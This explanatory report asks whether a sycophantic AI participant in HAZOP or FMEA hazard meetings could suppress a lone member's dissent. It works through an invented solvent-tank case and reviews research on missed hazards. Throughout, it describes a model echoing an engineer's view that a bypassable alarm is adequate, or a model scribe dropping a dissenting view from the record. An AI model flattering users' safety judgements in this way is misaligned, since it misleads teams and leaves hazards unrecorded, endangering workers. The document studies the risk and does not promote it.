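# Can a sycophantic AI participant suppress dissent in HAZOP and FMEA teams?

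## How a hazard team works and where an AI participant enters

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which a team works through the design of an industrial plant one section at a time and asks how each section could depart from what its designers intended. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a related method, a team lists the ways each part of a product or step of a process can fail, what would follow, and which failures to deal with first. The process industries (chemicals, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals) call such studies process hazard analyses (PHAs). HAZOP is the most common PHA method in the world, according to Primatech, a process-safety firm that sells HAZOP software. *Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, traces HAZOP to work at the chemical company ICI in 1963.

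Both methods rest on the hope that people who know different things about a plant will think of most of what could go wrong if they go through it slowly together. Large language models now draft hazard lists for these teams, prompt them with questions, write up their discussions and comment on their conclusions. These models tend to agree with their users. No published experiment appears to have put an overly agreeable model into a real hazard study, so it is still unknown whether this tendency can make a team miss a hazard that one of its members would otherwise have raised. Any answer must therefore draw on research into hazard teams, conformity, model behaviour and AI members of other human groups, and parts of it will be inference.

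### HAZOP step by step

The leader first divides the plant into nodes, usually vessels or lengths of pipe but sometimes steps in a written procedure. For each node, the team states the design intent, which is what that part of the plant should do, such as how much liquid should flow, at what temperature, and from where to where. The team then combines one parameter of that intent, such as flow, pressure or level, with a guide word. The basic guide words are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Each meaningful pairing is a deviation, such as "no flow", "more level" or "reverse flow".

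Some pairings of guide word and parameter take thought to interpret. For "as well as flow," the team has to ask what else could happen in the pipe while liquid moves through it, such as a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe. Primatech warns that teams that pick deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones.

For every deviation, the team looks for causes, traces each cause to its consequence, and lists the safeguards, meaning the devices and procedures that prevent the outcome or limit the harm. Haugen and Rausand sort safeguards by whether they detect a deviation, as an alarm does, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating, or relieve the plant of it. If the team judges the safeguards too weak, it recommends an action and names someone to carry it out. The team records all of this in a table called the worksheet, then moves on to the next guide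 word. Primatech estimates that a simple node takes two hours, a medium one two to four, and a complex one four to six or more, so a plant with forty medium nodes would occupy a team for 80 to 160 hours.

One invented example will serve throughout. A road tanker delivers solvent to a storage tank. The team has reached the deviation "more level", and the draft row of the worksheet looks like this:

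| Column | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Solvent storage tank and its filling line |
| Deviation | More level |
| Cause | The tanker holds more than the tank has room for, and the driver keeps pumping |
| Consequence | The tank overflows and the vapour may catch fire |
| Safeguard | High-level alarm |
| Action | None |

The process engineer has just called the alarm an adequate safeguard. The operator, who looks after deliveries, is the only person in the room who knows that people often bypass it during transfers. The alarm only detects a high level, and someone still has to hear it and stop the pump. Once it is bypassed, no safeguard in that row prevents the mistake from causing a spill. Before the operator has spoken, a language model connected to the meeting posts a comment on the shared screen agreeing with the engineer. If the operator speaks anyway, the team may well ask for an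 automatic shut-off or a lock on the bypass. If not, the team records no action for that row.

### FMEA step by step

FMEA starts from parts and functions rather than from deviations. Its international standard is IEC 60812, published in Britain as BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018). Under that standard, the team divides the item or process into elements and states what each should do. For each element, the team lists the failure modes (the ways it can fail), the existing controls, the effects nearby and on the whole system, and the causes. The team then ranks the failures and decides on actions.

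The traditional ranking uses three scores, each from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection is how likely the failure is to slip past the existing checks, so a higher score is worse on all three. In the version that Florida International University (2012) teaches, a team of five to seven people assigns the scores and multiplies them to get a risk priority number (RPN).

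Suppose a team scores the failure mode "gives no warning at high level" for the alarm on the solvent tank. It might choose 9 for severity because a fire could kill someone, 3 for occurrence because the hardware is reliable, and 4 for detection, which gives an RPN of 9 × 3 × 4 = 108. If the operator then mentions the bypass, occurrence rises to 7 and the RPN to 252. The tank and the scores are invented, but they show how the operator's knowledge can enter an FMEA by changing a single score. If the operator had not mentioned the bypass, nobody reading the RPN of 108 later could tell that something was missing from it.

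Multiplying the scores has the well-known drawback that a deadly failure can get the same result as a trivial one. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), one failure scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, for a combined score of 240. It rarely gets past inspection but can kill a customer when it does. Another failure scores 3, 8 and 10, which also gives 240, but at worst it causes a minor annoyance. Under older practice, teams therefore had to give attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its combined score.

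In 2019 two car-industry associations, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with action priority tables. According to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, the tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, in Bioprocess Online, explains that the team must find suitable actions or better controls at high priority and should do so at medium priority. SAE International (2021) introduced the same method in its FMEA standard, J1739, while IEC 60812 still describes the RPN in an annex, alongside a variant calculation and a matrix. The new tables correct the arithmetic, but the occurrence score still comes from what the people in the room have said.

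### Who is in the room, and what the rules require

A HAZOP team usually has three to eight members, and Primatech advises that most should come from the plant. Its typical list includes design and process engineering, operations, maintenance, control systems and process safety, and it wants both operators and maintenance staff present. Haugen and Rausand's basic team for a process plant consists of a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer. They list the operating team leader and the maintenance engineer only as additions, "depending on the actual process", so the basic team would not include the person who knows about the bypassed alarm.

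The facilitator, also called the HAZOP leader, plans the study, starts each discussion with a guide word and a parameter, keeps to the schedule and sees that the team leaves nothing out. Haugen and Rausand want this person to have no responsibility for the process under study. The scribe fills in the worksheet, although many leaders type it themselves, which Primatech describes as a subtle but powerful form of control over the team. Primatech also requires a scribe to be able to start typing as soon as a consensus emerges. This is efficient, but a member who has not spoken by then has to reopen the entry instead of contributing to it.

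IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), known as IEC 61882, sets formal expectations for HAZOP teams, though it is a guide and not a law. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) shows how those expectations have changed. The leader, who conducted the study under the 2001 edition, facilitates it under the 2016 edition, preferably with a recorder to help. The team must be dedicated to the task and have the right competences, and its members must together cover all the relevant areas of knowledge. The 2016 edition drops the old norm of four to seven people. It also calls for a frank and open atmosphere of critical thinking in the meeting, instead of a positive one. The leader and a representative of management sign off on the final report, rather than the whole team.

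For FMEA, IEC 60812 has a clause on roles, responsibilities and competences, but BSI describes the standard as generic, with no specific guidance for safety applications.

In the US, a binding rule from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, accepts HAZOP and FMEA among several methods. The rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a team with expertise in engineering and process operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience and knowledge specific to the process, and one must know the method. Employers must consult employees and their representatives on how to conduct the analysis, give them access to the results, and resolve the team's recommendations promptly. They must also have a qualified team update the analysis at least every five years.

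So the rule would put somebody like the operator in the room. Its provisions on hazard analysis do not require the team to record a disagreement, however, and a silent operator satisfies them as well as a talkative one. (The invented tank might escape the rule altogether. OSHA exempts flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks if they stay below their normal boiling point without refrigeration. The example supposes that the company studies the tank anyway, as many would.)

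### What a lone-held hazard has to survive

The bypassed alarm is a lone-held hazard, one that only one team member knows of or suspects. It must pass four steps to reach the final record. First, the operator must notice it, which here means connecting an everyday habit at the loading bay with a row on a screen. Second, the operator must voice it. Third, the others must discuss it as a real possibility. Fourth, it must stay in the worksheet through typing, editing and the final report.

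If each link has some probability, given that the hazard got through the links before it, the chance of survival is the product of the four. Take 0.8 for noticing, 0.7 for voicing, 0.8 for taking up and 0.9 for keeping:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.40

These numbers only illustrate how such a chain behaves, and none of them was measured. If voicing drops from 0.7 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the product falls to 0.29. Better noticing alone could not restore it, because noticing would have to rise from 0.8 to 1.12, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even perfect noticing would raise the product only to 0.36. Improving take-up alone or record-keeping alone fails for the same reason. At least two links would have to improve. For instance, raising noticing and take-up to 0.95 each would bring the product back to about 0.41.

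An AI participant might help a team notice more hazards while making one member less willing to speak. The team could then be more likely to miss hazards that only that person knows about. Judging the AI by the number of useful suggestions it made would not reveal this loss.

The chain leaves out two ways a model could help. A model with access to shift logs might find the bypass without the operator. A model could also make it easier for the operator to speak. If the comment on the screen had been a question about whether anyone ever bypasses the alarm during transfers, the operator would have had an opening to mention it. Whether a model makes the hazard more or less likely to reach the team therefore depends on what it outputs and when, which is why sycophancy matters.

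### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with or affirm a person's view more than the evidence warrants. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) define it similarly in *Alignment Without Understanding*, as excessively or uncritically validating, amplifying or aligning with what a user asserts, whether the assertion concerns facts, judgements or feelings. Judgements, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, matter most for a hazard team.

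Three other things can look like sycophancy on a screen: politeness, justified agreement and plain error. A polite model might thank the engineer for a clear explanation and still object that nothing in the documents shows the alarm staying in service during transfers. If the documents include recent test records and a design that makes the alarm impossible to bypass, a model is right to endorse the engineer's view. A model that misreads the drawing and takes the alarm for an automatic shut-off valve will call the safeguard adequate whatever the engineer thinks. Du and colleagues similarly distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, which is output with no grounding in reality or in the available data. They point out that a sycophantic answer may even be accurate.

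A single reply seldom shows whether the model is being sycophantic. A better test is to run the model twice with the same documents, changing only the engineer's stated opinion. If the model agrees when the engineer calls the alarm adequate and agrees again when the engineer calls it inadequate, its answer depends on the engineer's opinion rather than on the plant.

Du and colleagues also observe that AI sycophancy is mostly reactive, appearing after a user has stated a view. In a hazard meeting, that would favour whoever speaks first, though this is an inference they did not test. They also note that sycophancy typically occurs between one user and one system, with no bystanders. In a HAZOP, other team members are present, and one of them may disagree. Studies of a single user and a chatbot cannot directly show how a model's agreement with the engineer affects the operator.

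### The seats an AI can take

In this report, an AI participant is a language model whose output the team sees during the study. It can take any of five roles. A drafter fills in worksheet rows before the team meets. A prompter suggests deviations, causes or questions for people to consider. A scribe turns the discussion into worksheet entries. A commentator responds to what people have proposed, as the model in the tank example does. A facilitator runs the meeting.

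*Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 products and found two that used AI. Kairos HAZOP Assistant relies mainly on fixed rules and engineering models of the plant. SALUS HAZOP AI used a language model to retrieve past incidents, propose questions for the team and pre-fill the HAZOP table, so it was both a prompter and a drafter. Users found it cumbersome to type in descriptions of their equipment, the model sometimes invented incidents, and the developer halted work on the tool.

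Since then, the drafter's role has drawn the most research. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried to automate the analysis of a portable water production system with carefully engineered prompts. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19 to 37 per cent of model-written scenarios were valid. For FMEA, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews systems that generate failure modes, causes and effects, and lists inconsistent severity, occurrence and detection scores among their limitations. Vendors have also entered the field, and Refining India (2025) carried an article promoting an "AI companion" that performs the HAZOP study from a description of the plant. These sources show that people are building AI drafters, but not how many plants use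 them.

The commercial push for AI is clearest in the role of scribe. *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, a webinar page from the software vendor Kenexis, describes a model that turns the meeting transcript into documentation. The page claims that this cuts the time for a study by more than half. Slides from Purdue University's *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI* describe the same arrangement in more detail. The software transcribes the discussion by participant and is prompted for a short summary of, for example, the consequence of a given cause. The result goes into the right cell of the worksheet.

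A scribe can leave a view out of the record, though it may seem the most harmless of the five. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety analysis, describes an arrangement in which people do all the safety reasoning and the AI handles only formatting, cross-referencing and documentation. In the paper's model, this leaves human reasoning undisturbed as long as the two kinds of work stay separate. They are harder to separate when the AI summarises an argument. If the engineer and the operator disagree about the alarm and the software condenses their exchange into one line, that line may keep one view and omit the other.

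Most of the evidence on AI prompters and commentators comes from practitioners describing what a model could do. SynergenOG's *AI in HAZOP*, a consultancy's article about 2026 practice, describes a model that transcribes discussions, drafts consequence statements, notifies the team of missing safeguards and retrieves similar incidents to challenge assumptions. PSM Report's *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* gives the example of a tool that identifies a cause the team has overlooked, which the team must then validate. Both describe a model that adds ideas or questions the team's, whereas a sycophantic commentator would do the opposite. The title of a talk at a 2023 meeting of CCPS, a process-safety body, asks whether AI has a place in PHA facilitation, but the title doesn't show that anyone has used AI as a facilitator.

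The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' 2025 programme included talks on AI-enabled HAZOP and on using AI to make PHA more efficient (AIChE, 2025), and its draft programme for a 2026 congress had a session on generative AI for hazard analysis. Chemical Engineering's *Survey results provide insights into process safety challenges in 2025* reports that 42 per cent of respondents in process safety were using AI or planning to, but this figure combines current and planned use. Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety* covers a 2026 survey of nearly 1,100 leaders in workplace safety generally. About 20 per cent used AI extensively for tasks such as hazard identification and incident prediction, and another 62 per cent used it to a moderate or limited degree. Neither survey's figures show how many HAZOP or FMEA meetings include a language model.

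The model in the tank example acts as a commentator because its agreement is easiest to see in that role. The same endorsement could reach the operator if the model had a different role. It might have entered "high-level alarm" in the safeguard column as a drafter a week before the meeting, or as a scribe as soon as the engineer stopped talking.

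## How many hazards teams miss, and how that is measured

If the operator in the tank example says nothing about the bypassed alarm, the worksheet will look the same as one from a plant where nobody bypasses it. No one has a complete list of a plant's hazards to check the worksheet against. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) points out that a team can never be certain it has found them all. Researchers therefore estimate misses indirectly. Some have a second team repeat the study, then compare the two teams' lists. Others take reports of real accidents and count how many a study identified, or would have identified, in advance.

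### Estimating the total from two lists

One way to use two lists is capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, then later catch a second batch. If half the animals in the second batch have tags, the first catch probably took about half the population. Caseley, Guerra and Froome apply the same reasoning to hazards in *Measuring Hazard Identification*.

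Suppose N hazards exist. Team 1 finds N1 of them, team 2 finds N2, and N12 hazards are on both lists. Team 2's list is a sample of all the hazards, and team 1 found a fraction N12/N2 of that sample. If team 1 did equally well on the hazards outside the sample, it found the same fraction of the whole:

N1 / N = N12 / N2, and therefore N = N1 × N2 / N12

In the paper's example, one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 30, and 15 are on both lists. The first team found half of the hazards on the second team's list, so its 20 should be about half of the total, which makes the total about 40. The two lists together contain 35 different hazards, which leaves about five that neither team found.

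The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice some hazards are easier to spot than others, which alone breaks the assumption. Caseley and colleagues describe a 30-item list that contains every item on a 20-item list. The formula then gives a total of 30, as if the team with the longer list had found everything. But the other team may have done a cursory study and picked up only the obvious hazards.

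The error can be very large. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and two teams each have a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy hazard and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team lists 50 hazards, and 41 appear on both lists, so the formula gives an estimate of 50 × 50 / 41 = 61 hazards in total. Together the teams have found 59 different hazards, so they seem to have missed only two, when they have actually missed 41, nearly all of them hard.

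Hazards that only one person knows about are likely to be among those that are hard to find. A truly separate second team from the same plant would not include the one operator who knows about the bypass. The estimate also can't show why a hazard is missing. It counts a hazard that nobody thought of the same as one that the operator thought of and kept quiet about.

### Two contractors, one specification

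Caseley and colleagues tried the method on a British defence project where two companies were competing to supply equipment for a vehicle. Both worked to the same user requirements and safety standard, and put similar effort into the early safety work. An independent safety auditor matched their hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the first results, matched them again at the end.

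| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated share found by contractor 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Estimated share found by contractor 2 | 49% | 88% |

The midpoint figures leave out some optional enhancements that the project later dropped. With those included, the lists had 46 and 40 hazards, again with 22 in common, and the estimated total was about 84.

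By the end, the formula gave an estimate of only about one hazard missing from both lists. That estimate is probably too low, because both contractors used HAZOP together with checklists and their experience of similar projects, which could have led them to the same familiar hazards. Each had also overlooked a simple hazard that the other listed, excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other.

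Caseley and colleagues suggest that the lists converged because the work had matured. The change of auditor may also have contributed, since matching hazards takes judgement. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level", which might also cover noise that reveals a position to the enemy. One listed stress, poor training and poor technical publications separately, where the other listed only "human error". An auditor who treats loosely similar entries as the same hazard will find a larger overlap and estimate that fewer hazards were missed.

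Incomplete records also make matching harder. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operators and found that some recorded only the items that led to an action, while others made an entry for every guide word. If a hazard is missing from the first kind of record, the team may have missed it, or may have discussed it and decided the existing safeguards were good enough.

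### Checking a study against accidents

The Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas used three measures of how well a hazard study works. The HAZOP results in this table come from Caseley and colleagues' summary of that research.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards that one person or team found, divided by all the hazards found in the experiment | 100% in one of three experiments, but as low as 50% when deviations and underlying factors also counted |
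| Coverage | Hazards that the method found, divided by all those found in the experiment that the method is designed to look for | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the method found, divided by all the hazards in those reports | 71% |

Reliability tends to overstate the share of hazards a team has found, because the total includes only hazards that somebody found. Two teams that missed exactly the same hazards could both score 100 per cent. At the midpoint of the defence project, contractor 1 had found 45 of the 56 known hazards, a reliability of 80 per cent, but the capture-recapture estimate of its share of all hazards was 67 per cent.

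Testing validity against accident reports can reveal hazards that all the teams missed, because the reports don't depend on what the teams thought of. But a plant may run for decades without having the accident that a study missed. Suokas's 1985 doctoral dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, used both accident records and parallel studies by independent analysts. It attributes many of the omissions to how analysts search, which is closer to using rules of thumb than to following an algorithm.

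Suokas and Pyy (1988) made a larger comparison with accidents in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, then judged which contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified. The result was 55 per cent of factors overall, with 66 per cent of physical causes, 49 per cent of human causes, and 33 per cent of causes in management and information. Maintenance errors were among the hardest to identify. These figures rest on the researchers' judgement of what a study would have found, as no team carried out the studies. The pattern still suggests that teams may miss a hazard like the bypassed alarm, which comes from what people do during deliveries and does not appear on any drawing.

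*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) similarly reports that studies that look back after an incident commonly find that teams had identified only half of the important scenarios. These studies may make hazard teams look worse than they are, because they start from accidents, and a hazard that a team found and fixed is less likely to cause one.

Wu and Lind reproduce a list of 17 ways a HAZOP can go wrong, with examples from accident investigations. One is giving credit to a safeguard that nobody has maintained, as in the disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, where two alarms, including a high-level alarm, did not work. The invented team makes much the same mistake when it relies on an alarm that people switch out of service.

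### When different teams repeat a HAZOP

Companies rarely pay for the same HAZOP twice, but some run the same process at several sites. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, a paper for an AIChE meeting, compared the hazard studies for two such processes. They found that a hazard was as likely to be recognised at only one site as at all of them.

A rough calculation suggests how many hazards each site may have missed. Suppose every hazard is equally easy to find, and each site finds it independently with probability p. With three sites, the chance that exactly one finds it is 3p(1 − p)², and the chance that all three do is p³. These are equal when p is about 0.63, or about 0.60 with five sites, so each site would be missing more than a third of the hazards. But some of the differences between sites may have been correct. Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that "identical"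 facilities rarely are identical, and a hazard that exists at only one site should appear in only one study. They also cite differences in method and in how teams judge likelihood and consequences.

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports better results from its own experiments. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80 per cent, and each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the teams' misses were independent, each team would have found about 95 per cent of the major scenarios, and both would have missed about one in 400.

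These figures warrant caution. The consultancy has not published the experiments, and it doesn't say how many sites or scenarios they covered or how it defined "major". Nor does it explain whether 80 per cent is a share of one team's list or of the two lists combined. It also has a commercial interest in showing that well-run HAZOPs work. The figures apply only to studies with expert members, an experienced leader and good documents. The consultancy thinks the bigger problem is that teams skip start-up, shutdown and maintenance, a gap it reports in more than 80 per cent of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited. Rushton and colleagues were also concerned that companies treated these operating modes inconsistently.

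*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European project in which seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store using HAZOP and various other methods. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events, which gives some support to the idea that teams find the worst hazards. However, the teams worked from the same documents and assumptions and visited the site together, which would make their lists more similar. The project also left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so it offers little evidence about hazards that only an operator would know.

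The same teams disagreed widely about how likely the accidents were. For the rupture or disconnection of the arm used to unload ammonia trucks, the highest estimate was 3.7 in a thousand per year and the lowest was 1.5 in ten million, nearly 25,000 times smaller. But most of the teams that estimated probabilities agreed on which scenarios were the most and least likely. In the defence project, the contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two of them, one contractor chose negligible and the other chose catastrophic. Differences between the designs explained most of the severity disagreements.

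### FMEA teams agree even less

In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams from different hospitals in the same English health trust carry out separate FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the results. Each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists. They did not agree on any of the top five. The RPNs added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other. One team made 26 recommendations and the other 39, with nine in common.

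For these lists, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failure modes, of which each team found about a third. This estimate is rough because the two hospitals may have had different problems and the teams may have described the same problem differently.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the teams' lists with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 (59 per cent) were of types the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed even though most of their findings differed.

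*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a more controlled comparison at a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Two teams of five, matched by profession, worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service. One team listed 72 risks in six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other listed 61 in two hours using a structured "what if" method. Capture-recapture, adjusted for small samples, gave an estimated total of 190 risks.

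The estimate depends heavily on how the researchers matched the lists. Two of them did this independently, but their initial agreement was only moderate, so they added a category for partial matches and counted each as half a match. With the simple formula, leaving out partial matches would give about 266 risks, and counting them as full matches would give about 151. Some of the disagreement between the teams must also come from their different methods and unequal time. But even the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious had no full match on the other list.

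The FMEA team in this study discussed whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The topic did not fit the structure of the process, so the team "parked" it, and it never reached the final results. In terms of the four steps that a hazard has to survive, the team noticed and voiced this one but lost it before the record was complete. Comparing the two final lists would not have revealed this. Potts and colleagues knew about it because observers in the room took notes.

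Radiotherapy studies show that people also disagree when they score the same list of failures. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*, two institutions' top-20 rankings shared only six failure modes. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator at a British centre listed 34 failure modes and sent them to team members to score separately. For half of them, members' scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points. When the team met, it settled the scores by consensus, removed two failure modes and added four.

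The final score can hide these disagreements. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that averaging members' separate scores produced different priorities from having the team agree on a score. They thought consensus might be the better procedure because members can explain and discuss their differences. But members must be willing to defend an unusual score. In the tank example, the operator would have to defend a 7 for occurrence when everyone else has said 3.

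The evidence suggests that ordinary teams miss many hazards, though nobody can give a single reliable rate. The differences between teams also make the effect of an AI participant hard to detect. If two teams without AI can differ on most of their findings, comparing one team that used a model with one that did not would show very little, because a single hazard missed due to the model would look like normal variation.

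### How a shared AI spoils the estimate

Capture-recapture becomes less trustworthy when both teams use the same model. Suppose a plant has 60 hazards, and the model gives both teams the same 20 in its draft worksheet. Each team then finds half of the other 40, independently of the other team. Each list has 20 + 20 = 40 hazards. The lists have in common the model's 20 and, on average, a quarter of the other 40, which makes 30. The formula gives:

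N = 40 × 40 / 30 = 53

The teams have found 50 different hazards between them, so only about three seem to be missing. The true number is 10. The problem gets worse as the model supplies more of the list:

| Hazards the model gives both teams | Length of each list | In common | Estimated total | Apparently missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 53.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
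| 40 | 50 | 45 | 55.6 | 0.6 | 5 |

The model does help in this example, since the teams miss fewer hazards when it supplies more of them. The formula just exaggerates the help. But the table assumes that the teams search equally hard with or without a draft. If the 20 drafted hazards led each team to find only a quarter of the other 40, the lists would have 30 hazards each, with 22.5 in common on average. The formula would estimate a total of 40 hazards, with 2.5 missing. In reality 22.5 would be missing, more than the 15 missed without any AI.

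A partial remedy is to remove the model's hazards before doing the calculation. In the original example, this leaves two lists of 20 with 10 in common, and the formula correctly gives 40. The teams would need to record which entries came from the model and keep that record through all later editing.

Removing the model's entries would not correct the estimate if the model had kept hazards off both teams' worksheets. Suppose it drafts nothing and only comments, but its agreement with the first speaker keeps the same 10 hazards off both worksheets. Each team finds half of the remaining 50. The two lists have 25 hazards each, with 12.5 in common on average, so the formula gives a total of 50, which leaves out the 10 suppressed hazards.

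Now suppose that the second team works without the model and finds half of all 60 hazards. The lists have 25 and 30 hazards, again with 12.5 in common, and the formula gives the correct total, 25 × 30 / 12.5 = 60. By that estimate, the first team found 42 per cent of the hazards and the second found 50 per cent, which reveals the loss. These numbers are invented, but if an agreeable model did suppress hazards in this way, two teams that both used it could not detect the loss by comparing their lists.

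## How facilitators, status and silence decide what is recorded

Comparing two hazard lists can show that a hazard is missing, but not whether anyone in the meeting knew about it. Researchers would have to watch the meetings to find that out, and very few have. Most accounts of how a team member's doubts go unrecorded come from professional facilitators. These accounts largely agree, and much of what they describe is plausible, but few give figures and none seems to have counted the hazards missed because someone kept quiet.

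Some doubts go unheard because the meeting never takes place. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics for an FMEA and completed eight. Seven fell through because participants had no time, and one because the unit could not find a suitable process. In the other three, the person responsible decided that an FMEA was unnecessary. Those decisions may have been correct, but the person in charge of the process also decided whether anyone would look for faults in it.

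### Fatigue and the clock

Noticing a hazard takes attention, which runs short in meetings that go on for days. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, write that a team gets much less done in the afternoon after a morning of brainstorming, and they advise half-day sessions. Feltoe (2013), a New Zealand consultant writing from experience in *HAZOP failure*, suggests starting at eight, finishing at three and taking a break every hour. Feltoe adds that the first sign of a tired team is a lack of response. The leader of a quiet meeting therefore can't easily tell whether people agree, are tired or are holding something back.

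Practitioners commonly say that hazard meetings speed up as they go on. Turner (2018), in *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, checked this with time stamps from a two-day HAZOP on a North Sea wellhead platform. The leader, who also typed the worksheet, logged when the team started each row. The team of fourteen produced 201 rows, at an average of three and a half minutes each, and got through more rows per hour as the study went on. The first of the five nodes took four hours and 17 minutes, and the fourth took 42 minutes.

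The faster pace does not prove that the team grew careless, because more than a fifth of the rows referred back to earlier ones, which takes little time. Turner also scored each row, giving one point for a new, fully developed hazard, less for copied material, and more if the row led to a recommendation. The points per hour held fairly steady. But this score depends entirely on what was written on the worksheet. The "more level" row for the solvent tank would score 1 if the operator kept quiet, and 2.5 if the operator spoke and the team recommended a lock on the bypass.

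In *Results Matter*, MacGregor also suspected fatigue after comparing three real HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with lists from another method, process flow failure modes (PFFM). A PFFM analyst follows the flow through the drawings, imagines each component failing or an operator making a mistake, and enters these causes in the worksheet before the team meets. The HAZOP leaders had left the cause column empty to avoid steering their teams.

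| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 62 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit | 688 | 1,470 |

At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 96 per cent as many causes as the PFFM analyst for the first node but only 20 per cent as many for the last. MacGregor suggests that the team had grown tired or run short of time. At the gas well, however, the share rose from 46 per cent for the first node to 90 per cent for the last. The count also depends on the node. A PFFM analyst asks six standard questions about every stream that enters the facility, so a node with several incoming streams will produce a long PFFM list however alert the HAZOP team was.

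MacGregor's main conclusion is that HAZOP teams miss about half of all causes. But MacGregor has promoted PFFM for years, and the comparison favours it. For the two smaller facilities, the PFFM list came from desk work. At the coking unit, a later team carried out a full PFFM study using a diagram checked on site, and only one operator took part in both studies. No independent judge decided which of the extra causes were real hazards. MacGregor also estimates that one leader's studies in a year could leave about 32 serious hazards unidentified, assuming that 10 per cent of the missed causes could lead to a leak and that 10 per cent of those lack adequate safeguards. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), an earlier conference paper on meeting dynamics and missed hazards, used the same kind of comparison.

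One finding is easier to trust because it goes against PFFM. At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team listed five causes that no analyst could have found in the drawings and that only operations or maintenance staff could have known about. They concerned where equipment stood, how often staff sent cleaning devices through the pipes, and special maintenance problems. The bypassed alarm fits a related warning that Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present at HAZOP's beginnings, gave in 1997 about software that automates the method. As Pasman and Rogers recount it, Kletz pointed out that a serious hazard may not be visible on the drawings and may come up only because someone on the team knows about it.

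### Rank and other reasons for silence

An operator who has noticed a problem may still hesitate to contradict an engineer who has just called the alarm adequate. Western Australia's safety regulator, the Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, covers this situation in its 2024 information sheet *Human factors in the HAZOP process*. It describes authority bias, the tendency to trust an expert's opinion whatever its content, and groupthink, in which members go along with a decision they may not individually share. The regulator also says that the facilitator's position can affect whether people speak up. It recommends facilitators who are as impartial as reasonably possible and with whom the team feels comfortable speaking openly.

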